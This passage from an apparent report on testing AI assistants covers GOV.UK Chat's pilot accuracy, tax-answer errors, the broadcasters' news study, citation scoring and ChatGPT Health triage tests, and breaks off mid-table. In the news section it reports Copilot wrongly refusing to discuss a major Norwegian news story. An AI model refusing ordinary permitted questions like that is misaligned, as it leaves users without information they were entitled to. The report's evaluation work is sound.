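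The team also has a regression testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, that runs stored inputs through individual parts of the system and compares the results with expected ones. Testing the parts separately helps the team tell whether a bad answer came from the search, the router or the final draft. Somebody has to update the expected answers whenever the rules change. GDS avoids fixes aimed at particular questions because an improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages.

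For the pilots, the team reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs and 419 conversations from the website, and the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard that GDS applies to published content. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question.

GDS doesn't say how many people graded each answer, how often they agreed, or how much of the final score came from the automated judge. A minister's written reply in Parliament in March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), referred to "independent evaluation" of the assistant's effectiveness. The graders GDS describes came from its own staff and other departments. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked on safety and jailbreaks.

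### What the pilot figures mean

The 10,136 web users asked 23,838 questions, a little over two each, and the 641 app testers asked 2,670, about four each. Together, 10,777 users asked 26,508 questions, which agrees with the rounded totals that GDS published.

The rise in accuracy from 76% to 90% is harder to check. GDS calls 76% its earliest benchmark, but in another ministerial reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Vallance (2024) put accuracy in the first user test of 2023 at 80%. Both figures may be right if they come from different sets of questions. The questions had certainly changed by the time of the 90% figure, which covers all topics, while the web pilot covered business. The models, documents and users had changed too. The share of answers that were not accurate fell from 24% to 10% on GDS's figures, or from 20% to 10% using the minister's starting figure. Either would be a large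 improvement, but neither compares the old and new systems on the same questions.

GDS also reports that the assistant answers 88% of in-scope questions, and doesn't state outright which answers the 90% covers. The two figures together narrow it down. If the assistant answers only 88 questions in 100, it can't give accurate answers to 90 of them. So the 90% must mean either the share of accurate answers among those the assistant gave, which is selective accuracy, or a score in which abstaining counts as accurate. The first is more natural. For 1,000 in-scope questions, the choice makes little difference, assuming that both figures describe the same version of the assistant:

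| Result | 90% of the answers given | 90% with every abstention counted as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 792 | 780 |
| Answer that fell short | 88 | 100 |
| No answer | 120 | 120 |

About 79% of in-scope questions therefore get an accurate answer. GDS's headline figure of 90% is correct for the questions the assistant answers, but users also care about the 79%, because 12 in 100 get no answer. Under the abstention rule, answers that are 90% accurate are worth giving only if a wrong answer does less than ten times the harm of no answer. Questions about opening hours easily meet that condition, but a question about a visa deadline probably doesn't.

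It is also unclear what share of the questions was "in scope". GDS reviewed 1,338 of the 2,670 questions that testers asked, almost exactly half. Either the team took a sample, or the guidance couldn't answer the other half. In the second case, only about 400 of every 1,000 messages got an accurate answer, though some of the others may have been greetings or jokes.

At the same rates, roughly 1,300 answers would have fallen short of the standard in seven weeks after the soft launch if all 15,000 questions were in scope, or about 660 if half were. Many of those would have been incomplete in ways that did no harm.

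### How precise is 90%?

A sample can be lucky or unlucky even if the graders make no mistakes. For a share p measured on n answers, the usual estimate of the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. With 900 accurate answers out of 1,000, that is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0186

or about 2 percentage points either way. The true accuracy probably lies between 88% and 92%. The app review is of this size, since 88% of 1,338 questions is 1,177 answers, which gives a margin of 1.7 points. Had GDS measured both 76% and 90% on 1,000 answers each, the gap of 14 points would have a margin of about 3, so chance wouldn't explain it.

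Halving the margin of error takes four times as many graded answers. The margin also widens quickly when a team splits the sample. If 100 of the 1,000 answers concern benefits and 90 of them are accurate, the margin for benefits alone is 6 points. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but app testers asked roughly four questions each, often on one subject, so the real margin is probably a bit wider. The formula also doesn't account for bias in who took part, and GDS recruited the app testers through Apple's TestFlight, which excludes Android users.

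The evidence on user satisfaction is much weaker. GDS reports that 73% of app users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, and it lists 45 survey responses for the app pilot. The percentages match 33 and 29 of those 45 responses, which gives margins of error of 13 and 14 percentage points. The 2023 prototype scored almost the same with 157 respondents, so the surveys provide no evidence that users noticed the improvement in accuracy, which they may have been unable to detect.

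A sample of 1,000 answers is even less useful for measuring rare, serious errors. Suppose one answer in 2,000 wrongly tells somebody that they have lost a benefit, which would affect 500 people a year if the assistant gave a million answers. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of missing the error entirely. GDS would have to grade about 6,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one case.

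Targeted tests need far fewer questions if the team can guess where the errors are. Suppose one question in 100 involves an income limit, and the assistant gets one in 20 of those badly wrong. The overall rate is still one in 2,000, but 60 questions about income limits now give a 95% chance of finding an error, the same chance as 6,000 random questions. Targeted tests can't estimate overall accuracy, because they are deliberately unrepresentative, and they will miss anything that nobody thought to ask about, so a deployer needs random tests as well.

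GDS had red teams try to jailbreak the system before each release, and the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts that GDS counted during the pilots. That result is still compatible with a true jailbreak success rate of about 0.6%, and GDS gives no guarantee. Its published methods include no comparable test for harmful mistakes about money, such as a set of questions built around thresholds and exceptions. HMRC's experts may have written one. The answers that outsiders collected after the launch suggest that such a test would have been useful.

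### How people read answers, links and warnings

The Government Digital Service (GDS) began its design research with a problem from the 2023 trial, in which some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted GOV.UK. GDS's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) lists three beliefs that came up in later research. Some people thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought it couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and some thought they would spot any mistake.

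The last belief is probably the most dangerous, because people who expect a mistake to look strange can accept a warning that the assistant makes mistakes and still feel no need to check its answers.

The team tried several designs, including deliberately provocative ones, to see what people noticed. The crown logo made the tool seem trustworthy, boxes around the text drew attention to the answers, and yellow made it feel friendlier. GDS gave the assistant its own look so that it wouldn't have all the authority of the main site, and avoided pictures of robots and magic because they obscure how the technology works.

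Neither a short warning on the start page nor a separate page headed "before you start" was effective enough. GDS then put the warnings into the chat as messages that appeared one at a time, and asked users to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained that a confident answer could be false and that this was true of all generative AI. After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate. That was a much higher share than before, although GDS had worded the earlier question differently.

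Understanding a warning is also different from acting on it, as Blanchard and colleagues found in their review. The links are meant to make checking easy. They started as a list to show developers which pages the search had found, and testers then began using them to read further or for reassurance. GDS saw that the links had become a mark of credibility, which could add to automation bias if people don't open them. GDS reports that people appreciated the links but doesn't say how many clicked them.

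The app has less room than the web version, so designers condensed three introductory messages into one, according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026). New users also see three screens on the assistant's purpose, the need to check answers, and the use of their data. GDS calls the risk of inaccuracy "small" and unavoidable, but "small" seems an understatement when one answer in ten falls short of its own standard. The 80% figure came from the longer web version, so it doesn't show how well people understand the shorter one.

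The assistant also uses earlier messages to interpret new ones. The official guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), recommends clearing the chat before changing the subject because this makes answers more accurate. Few people are likely to read that page first, so software that detected a change of subject and offered to start a new chat would probably help more than the guidance does.

### Tax answers and the comparison with a helpline

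The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people who can't afford an adviser, asked the assistant a series of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praised some answers. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, the assistant gave the correct limit of £10,000, mentioned that other factors could matter and explained how HMRC collects the tax when no return is required.

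Asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, the assistant wrongly answered that none would be. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a lot of tax on a house they received nothing for. Yet the assistant refused to tell Flanagan how to reduce inheritance tax. The guardrail seems to be triggered by questions that sound like requests for advice, but a wrong answer to a plain question about whether tax is due can do just as much damage.

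A third answer was partly right. The assistant was asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their heating payment, and it began with a confident no. That is correct only if the person's other income doesn't take their total above £35,000. Further down, the answer suggested checking the limit and linked to the right page, but LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line. Streaming would make that more likely, since the first line would appear on its own for a few seconds.

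Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* recounts a similar answer, which The Times reported from a test of the assistant. Asked what would happen to someone's eligibility for tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000, the assistant replied that they would stay eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. Eligibility ends when adjusted net income goes above £100,000, so someone with exactly that income might still qualify. But a parent who relied on the answer wouldn't have learned that a little more income could end their eligibility. A clarifying question would have helped, but the assistant didn't ask one.

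Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, told The Times that such answers were misleading and came across as advice. According to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*, the department disputed this and called the answers appropriate.

LITRG found lower accuracy than the government's 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both results can be right, because the assistant may be less accurate on tax than on other subjects. If tax made up 30% of questions and the assistant got 80% of those right, it would average 90% overall by getting about 94% of the rest right. Chance could also explain some of the difference. In a test of 20 questions, an assistant that is 90% accurate will get three or more wrong about a third of the time. LITRG's evidence is therefore more useful for showing which errors happen than how often. Since tax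 is among the subjects users ask about most, GDS ought to publish a separate accuracy figure for it.

The government's reply is that people should compare the assistant with what they had before. Its launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI tool*, said that some call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that the assistant could answer up to half of callers' questions. Callers who give up on hold get no answer, and people may read the wrong page when they search alone. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, went further and told The Times that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context".

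GDS's pilots didn't collect the evidence needed to support Murray's claim. The methods GDS lists include surveys, diaries, timed tasks and graded answers, but no grading of helpline calls. GDS also says the assistant beats widely used consumer chatbots on government questions, but doesn't give the scores. DSIT makes a more modest comparison in its transparency record, reporting that people found the assistant faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone, and about the same as using the site's search.

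Comparing single answers is also a problem because, as the Public Sector Network essay argues, a helpline adviser can ask about other income, look at the caller's record and pass a difficult case to a colleague. According to HMRC, its older digital assistant also asks users to choose between possible meanings and lets them move to a webchat with an adviser. Some people in the GOV.UK pilots wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their details, and GDS is still working on a way to transfer them to one.

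Researchers could run a fair test without much difficulty by putting the same 500 questions to the assistant, to helpline staff and to people using the search, then grading all the answers to one standard and recording the waiting times. With that many answers from each, a gap between 85% and 90% would be just large enough to be statistically significant. They would also have to weigh the errors by the harm they cause, because ten incomplete answers about driving licences matter less than one wrong answer that leads to an unexpected tax bill.

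For now, users bear most of the consequences of a wrong tax answer. Which? explains that HMRC may be bound by its own mistaken advice if a taxpayer reasonably relied on it, but the assistant's repeated reminders to check its answers make that argument unlikely to succeed. LITRG recommends taking a screenshot of every answer. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so it could search for everyone who received the same wrong statement about gifts. Users can see their own conversations for 90 days, and GDS could show them a correction there.

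## The European broadcasters' test of news answers

GOV.UK Chat answers from one government's guidance, and its search index updates as departments change pages. ChatGPT and similar consumer assistants have a harder task with news questions because they search the open web, where articles from different years appear together, and the right answer can change overnight. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested four of these assistants. Journalists graded 2,709 answers to a common set of news questions and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

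### How the test worked

Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity in 14 languages. They chose the free versions with default settings, because that is probably what most people use.

The 30 core questions came from searches by the broadcasters' audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers chose questions that most of the broadcasters had covered, without regard to difficulty, and didn't try to trick the assistants. Some broadcasters added questions about local news. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the block for the test.

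The assistants produced their answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Then 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They assessed factual accuracy, quotations, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it hadn't expressed. A factual error counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Graders judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, not by later developments.

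### What the journalists found

The table gives the share of answers with a significant problem. Its last column comes from the raw counts in the report and leaves out misquotation.

| Assistant | Any kind of problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

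Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. Without it, the overall rate falls to about 34% and the rate for sourcing to 18%. Gemini did not link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to RTVE" with no link to the Spanish broadcaster. Yet Gemini also had the fewest significant factual errors, so a deployer has to measure sourcing and factual accuracy separately.

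The full title of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives the rate of misrepresentation as 45%. That overstates the result, because the figure includes correct answers with no link, which are hard to check but don't misrepresent anything. Factual errors and misquotations together affected 20% of answers, which is still a serious problem.

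Of the 1,053 answers that included a quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity invented quotations from their union and the city council.

The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. That refusal rate looks far too low, since about one answer in five could mislead the reader on the facts. Some of the refusals were also mistakes. Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that it could not discuss the Frosta case, one of Norway's biggest recent news stories, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients. The subject had probably triggered a guardrail.

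Error rates also depended heavily on the question. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

### Three graded answers

On 28 May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the Pope was. It named Francis, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. One of its two links led to Wikipedia's article about Yle itself. Copilot made the same mistake for the Dutch broadcaster NOS, even though its answer also gave the date of Francis's death. A check for contradictions within the answer could have caught Copilot's error. Repeated sampling might well have missed ChatGPT's error, because twelve years of text named Francis as Pope.

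The Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator. ChatGPT replied that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, and cited an SRF article, but the article said the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary. ChatGPT's claim is probably true, since EU institutions have criticised Hungary in public many times. But a reader who didn't open the link would have credited SRF with something it hadn't reported.

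The third error is harder to spot. The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, and ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The true share was therefore 86%, not the 11% the answer implied. Both of the answer's numbers appear in the source, so software that only looked for them there would have missed the error.

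### How much weight the figures can bear

The report includes no reply from the four companies. The closest it comes to a company's view is the OpenAI research by Kalai and colleagues on why tests reward guessing. That research helps explain the low refusal rate but doesn't contradict the error rates. The companies would still have some fair objections.

One limitation of the test is its choice of questions. Thirty popular questions from the spring of 2025, several of them about Donald Trump, can't represent everything people ask about the news. The organisers also had to choose the questions well in advance, which left out most breaking stories, where assistants tend to do worst. The results could therefore overstate or understate how often assistants get the news wrong.

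The test's prompts opened by asking for a particular broadcaster's sources, which is a bigger problem because ordinary users rarely do this. The report suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without finding a suitable page. If so, the test's design accounts for some of Gemini's 72%. But a deployer could easily cause the same fault by instructing its assistant to mention official guidance in every answer.

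The graders worked for news organisations with a stake in the result. Assistants may be drawing readers away from publishers, the report's foreword calls on regulators to act, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names kept graders from favouring one company over another but couldn't keep them from judging all of them harshly. Teams checked the evidence for every significant problem, but they worked for the same broadcasters as the graders. The rate of significant problems ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the report accepts that differences in how people applied the criteria probably contributed. Nobody graded the broadcasters' own articles in the same way. However, journalists who know a story are the most likely to notice when an answer has distorted it, and outsiders can check the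 many examples in the report.

The main limitation of these results now is the age of the models. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the free default by the time the report came out, and paying customers had better models even during the test. The rates therefore describe free assistants in mid-2025, and a risk assessment shouldn't treat them as current.

### What newer tests add

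The study's one comparison over time is between 362 answers the BBC graded in its earlier study and the 237 it contributed to this one, all from the same four assistants. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the earlier study used paid versions of three of the assistants. The fall in accuracy problems alone, from 31% to 25%, is small enough to be chance.

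There seems to have been no international round in 2026. When the EBU called for stronger AI governance in July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures. According to the report, its own method relies too heavily on journalists' time to be used regularly. Other researchers have since tested newer models with more automation.

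*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. Software generated the questions each day from that day's BBC News articles in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. These scores are much better than the broadcasters' results would suggest, but the multiple-choice format helped raise them. In a one-day check where the models had to answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

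Suzgun and colleagues traced 71.5% of the errors to the search, which either found nothing useful or found a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language pages gave 10 to 12%, and the models answered from the English pages. Every model did worst in Hindi. Questions containing a small false assumption were harder still. Four models that had scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19 to 70% on these.

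*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) split long answers into single claims and had an AI judge check each one. Among the models available in May 2026, GPT-5.5 made at least one false claim in 8.9% of its answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 41.1% and Grok 4.3 in 42.9%. Only 0.9 to 4.3% of individual claims were false, but an answer with 17 claims has 17 chances to contain an error, so longer answers are more likely to include at least one. Shorter answers can omit context, however. Copilot gave the shortest answers in the broadcasters' test, and 23% of them lacked important context, about twice the rate of the other assistants.

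The fact-checkers working with Wilde and colleagues struggled to agree on which claims were false, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly differed over how strict to be, such as whether the evidence justified saying "most states". The AI judge also called too many claims false. Error rates based on its verdicts are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many of a deployer's readers will be misled.

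The remaining problems may be shifting away from plain factual error. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement. The type of product matters too. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign states, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

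### Two ways to score citations

The broadcasters gave each answer a single rating for sourcing, which doesn't show whether the answer had bad links or too few. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures that separate these faults. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, and citation recall is the share of factual sentences that their citations fully support.

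Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant about returning a lamp and gets a five-sentence answer. The shop used to offer free returns by post but now charges for them.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Does the page support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| You can return most items within 30 days of delivery. | Current returns page; gift card page | Yes; no |
| If you bought the item in a sale, you have 14 days. | Current returns page; delivery page | Yes; no |
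| Returning it by post is free. | Last year's returns page | Yes |
| You will get your refund within 10 days of the shop receiving the item. | None | No citation |
| Would you like to start a return? | None | Not a factual sentence |

The answer has five citations, and three support their sentences, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. The last sentence is a question and doesn't count. Of the four factual sentences, three have full support, so recall is 3/4, or 75%.

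Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. If the assistant kept only the first link to the returns page, precision would rise to 100% but recall would fall to 25%. If it cited every page on the website after every sentence, recall would be nearly perfect but precision would be very low. If a sentence makes two claims and needs two pages to support all of it, both pages count towards precision.

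The third sentence is false but gets full marks because last year's page supports it. The fourth is true but lowers the score. Like groundedness, these measures don't test whether the sources are right. Copilot made this kind of error when its answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people grade four AI search engines and found average citation precision of 74.5% and citation recall of 51.5%. The answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, a finding that may still apply even though those products are long out of date. The likely reason is that some systems copied sentences from web pages, which matched their sources but often didn't quite answer the question. A team that adjusts its assistant to please users could therefore make its citations worse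 without noticing.

Software can now do much of this grading. *DeepTRACE* (2025) scores citations automatically, but its second measure differs from recall. It divides the number of accurate citations by the number of accurate citations possible, so an assistant loses marks for leaving out a second page that supports a sentence equally well. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and ten accurate citations were possible, so the first measure is 4/7 and the second is 4/10. A shop's customers probably need only one good link per sentence, so recall is the more useful measure.

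### Whether readers open the links

Most readers don't seem to check the sources. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may also overstate how often they do. Checking can also be a lot of work. Some of the broadcasters' journalists needed several hours to verify a single answer, and no ordinary reader will do that. Perplexity gave NRK 19 links with one answer but referred to only three of them in the text.

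Citations may still affect people who never open them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey which found that trust in AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. If so, a familiar name could make a wrong answer more convincing. Yle's journalists used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that make an answer look well researched but don't support it. The number of links is also a poor reason to trust an answer, since Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its answers but came fifth of six for accuracy.

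A survey can't show that citations cause people to believe false answers, however. That would take an experiment in which some people see a wrong answer with links and others see the same answer without them. The closest evidence suggests the opposite, since people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, covered in Blanchard's review, relied less on wrong answers when these came with source links. It therefore makes sense for deployers to show links, preferably one per claim and leading to the exact passage, and to track how often users open them. They shouldn't rely on those clicks to catch errors, some of which could lead to legal claims as well as complaints.

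### Testing an assistant against current sources

Ordinary regression tests give wrong results when facts change. If the stored answer to "Who is the Pope?" is still Francis, the test fails an assistant that correctly answers Leo and passes one that is out of date. The stored answers therefore need as much upkeep as the assistant.

Suppose a railway company runs an assistant that answers from its own website. Staff write each reference answer and record the date they checked it, the page it came from and the date it expires.

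| Question | Reference answer | Checked | Source page | Expires | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take a bicycle? | Yes, if you reserve a space | 1 December | Conditions of travel | After 12 months | Stable |
| How much is a single to the airport? | £12 | 1 December | Price list | 1 March, when fares change | Stable |
| Are trains running to the airport on Sunday? | Not until 6 pm; buses replace them | 4 December | Engineering notices | End of Sunday | Recent |
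| Why did the trains stop this morning? | The cause isn't known yet | 5 December, 9 am | Service updates | Noon the same day | Recent |

The last row matters because assistants tend to offer an explanation even when none is known. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini couldn't give a simple "we don't know" when that was the accurate answer. Unless some of the reference answers are "we don't know", the test will reward guessing.

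When an answer expires, software should withdraw the question until its owner rechecks it. Graders should also compare each reply with the answer that was correct at the time, as the broadcasters did. Replacing old questions takes regular work; Wilde and colleagues refresh about 500 of their roughly 3,000 prompts every month.

When a source page changes, somebody should update the reference answers and then rerun every question that depends on that page. The company can also record how long the assistant keeps giving the old answer, because a two-day delay hardly matters for a question about bicycles but makes an answer about Sunday's trains useless. A change to the model, the instructions or the search settings should trigger a rerun of the whole set of questions.

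For each test, the software should save the full text of the retrieved passages, so that staff can tell whether a wrong answer came from the search, the model or the page itself. The links in the answer aren't enough, because the pages may change before anyone investigates and the links may be incomplete. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the citations on screen as a full record of what a system retrieved. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the Gemini models returned redirect links that software couldn't trace to the underlying pages. A deployer that relies on a supplier's web search should find out before signing the contract whether it can save the retrieved text.

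The questions should resemble what passengers type, including their false assumptions. Someone might ask, "As the airport line is closed all week, can I get a refund?" when the line is closed only until 6 pm on Sunday. The assistant passes if it corrects the mistake before explaining refunds. The test should have the assistant answer in its own words, since multiple-choice questions would make it look better than it is.

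Finally, the company should score stable and recent facts separately. Suppose the assistant answers 97% of 400 stable questions and 70% of 100 recent ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 91.6%. If a strike then leads half of all passengers to ask about that day's trains, accuracy drops to 83.5%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. With separate scores, the company could have foreseen this drop and had the assistant link to the live service page for questions about today's trains while still answering questions about bicycles.

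## A triage test of ChatGPT Health: when to send the user to a person

A railway's assistant can link to a live service page when it might be wrong about Sunday's trains. But when a user describes chest pain, or a customer has a problem that no web page covers, an assistant has to pass the conversation to a person or tell the user to seek one. A widely reported test in early 2026 examined how well ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched on 7 January, tells people when to see a doctor. Clinicians call this judgement of urgency triage.

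### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, started testing two days after the product's launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two forms. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The team then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had offered false reassurance or false alarm, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made it hard to get care. They ran 16 versions of each of the 60 cases, each in a new chat, and collected 960 responses.

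ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency and state its confidence without asking any questions first. Three doctors who co-wrote the study had independently set the right level for each case from published guidelines. They agreed closely (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The table covers the half of the cases that had a single right level. The other half allowed two neighbouring levels.

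| Right level | Responses | Correct | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health sent none of the mild cases to an emergency department, but it mostly told those patients to book an appointment they didn't need. Including test results cut the share of mild cases rated as too urgent from 95% to 34%, but few people at home have such results.

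The 52% miss rate for emergencies comes from two conditions. In the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), 28 of the 33 misses were for a worsening asthma attack and five were for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned a warning sign and then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the team later tested four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across both sets it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often it misses emergencies among real users, but the results suggest that it has trouble with patients who are getting worse and don't yet look gravely ill.

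A friend's false reassurance or alarm made no significant difference when only one triage level was correct. When two levels were acceptable, it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, but nearly all of those stayed within the acceptable range. Race and sex had no significant effect, although the numbers were too small to rule one out.

The team also tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, in 224 responses. A banner linking to the 988 crisis line, the US suicide helpline, appeared in 41 of them. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message had no test results and in none when the message included normal results, which have no bearing on the danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that the banner appeared more often for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had, but the counts barely support this (25 of 128, or 20%, against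 16 of 96, or 17%). The inconsistency is a serious problem even without that difference. Showing a helpline number to somebody who doesn't need it does almost no harm, so a simple rule that shows it whenever suicide comes up would be much safer.

### OpenAI's reply and the retests

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety. Researcher Alex Ruani replied, in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health 'could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death', expert warns*, that a plausible risk of harm was enough to justify stronger safeguards. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that their format excluded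 hedged advice, but argue that real patients would describe their symptoms less completely and so get worse results.

The journal's referees had raised some of the same problems. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), one objected that the prompts didn't resemble what a patient would type and that only four cases were clear emergencies. The referee also noted that the variations hardly changed the output, so the study had not really run 960 separate tests.

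In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then gave the 60 original cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region. With the original prompt, the models rated the urgency of the four emergency cases too low 17% of the time. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When they kept that wording but required a one-letter answer, it was 21%.

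All the free answers that counted as too low had recommended care the same day, often with advice on when to go straight to an emergency department. The scale had no level for "today" between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", and the AI judges chose the lower one. A doctor who checked a sample also disagreed with the original study about the asthma case, and thought a visit within 24–48 hours could be appropriate.

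So risk assessments should not use the 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but the retest doesn't show that the advice is safe either. Of the free-form answers, 60% depended on something the model didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading. That advice is sensible for a patient who has a meter and comes back with the number, but much less useful to one who doesn't. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted replies, so that models can ask their questions before being scored.

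Tests on other cases give lower rates, but they still find misses:

- Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots rated 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies too low. Of all the errors, 97% were in the cautious direction.
- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% of high-risk cases too low, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.
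- *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* compares 22 OpenAI models. Only GPT-5 missed any emergencies, but the test included just two emergency cases.

### Why confidence is a poor sole trigger

Handing users to a person whenever ChatGPT Health reported low confidence would have helped little. In reply to a referee, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated that its stated confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. Within versions of the same case, confidence didn't predict accuracy.

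The published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of a threshold's effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, sending every answer that scores below 75% to a person would catch about 45% of the wrong answers, and the rest would still reach the patient. It would also send about 31% of the right answers to a person.

In the psychiatric test, the 15 chatbots reported "high" confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 of the emergencies they rated too low. A rule that escalated answers with lower confidence would have caught none of those 23. The models were probably confident in these errors because a model bases its answer and its confidence on the same reading of the case. If it takes "can speak in full sentences" as proof that the patient is safe, that mistake will make it both wrong and confident.

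Confidence also measures only how likely an error is, while the threshold for abstaining depends on how much harm the error would do. A deployer can use low confidence as one reason to escalate, but should never let high confidence override another reason.

### Five other triggers

Suppose an electricity company runs an assistant for its customers. Software can check for five things that don't depend on the model's rating of its own answer.

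| Trigger | Example | What the software checks | What it can miss |
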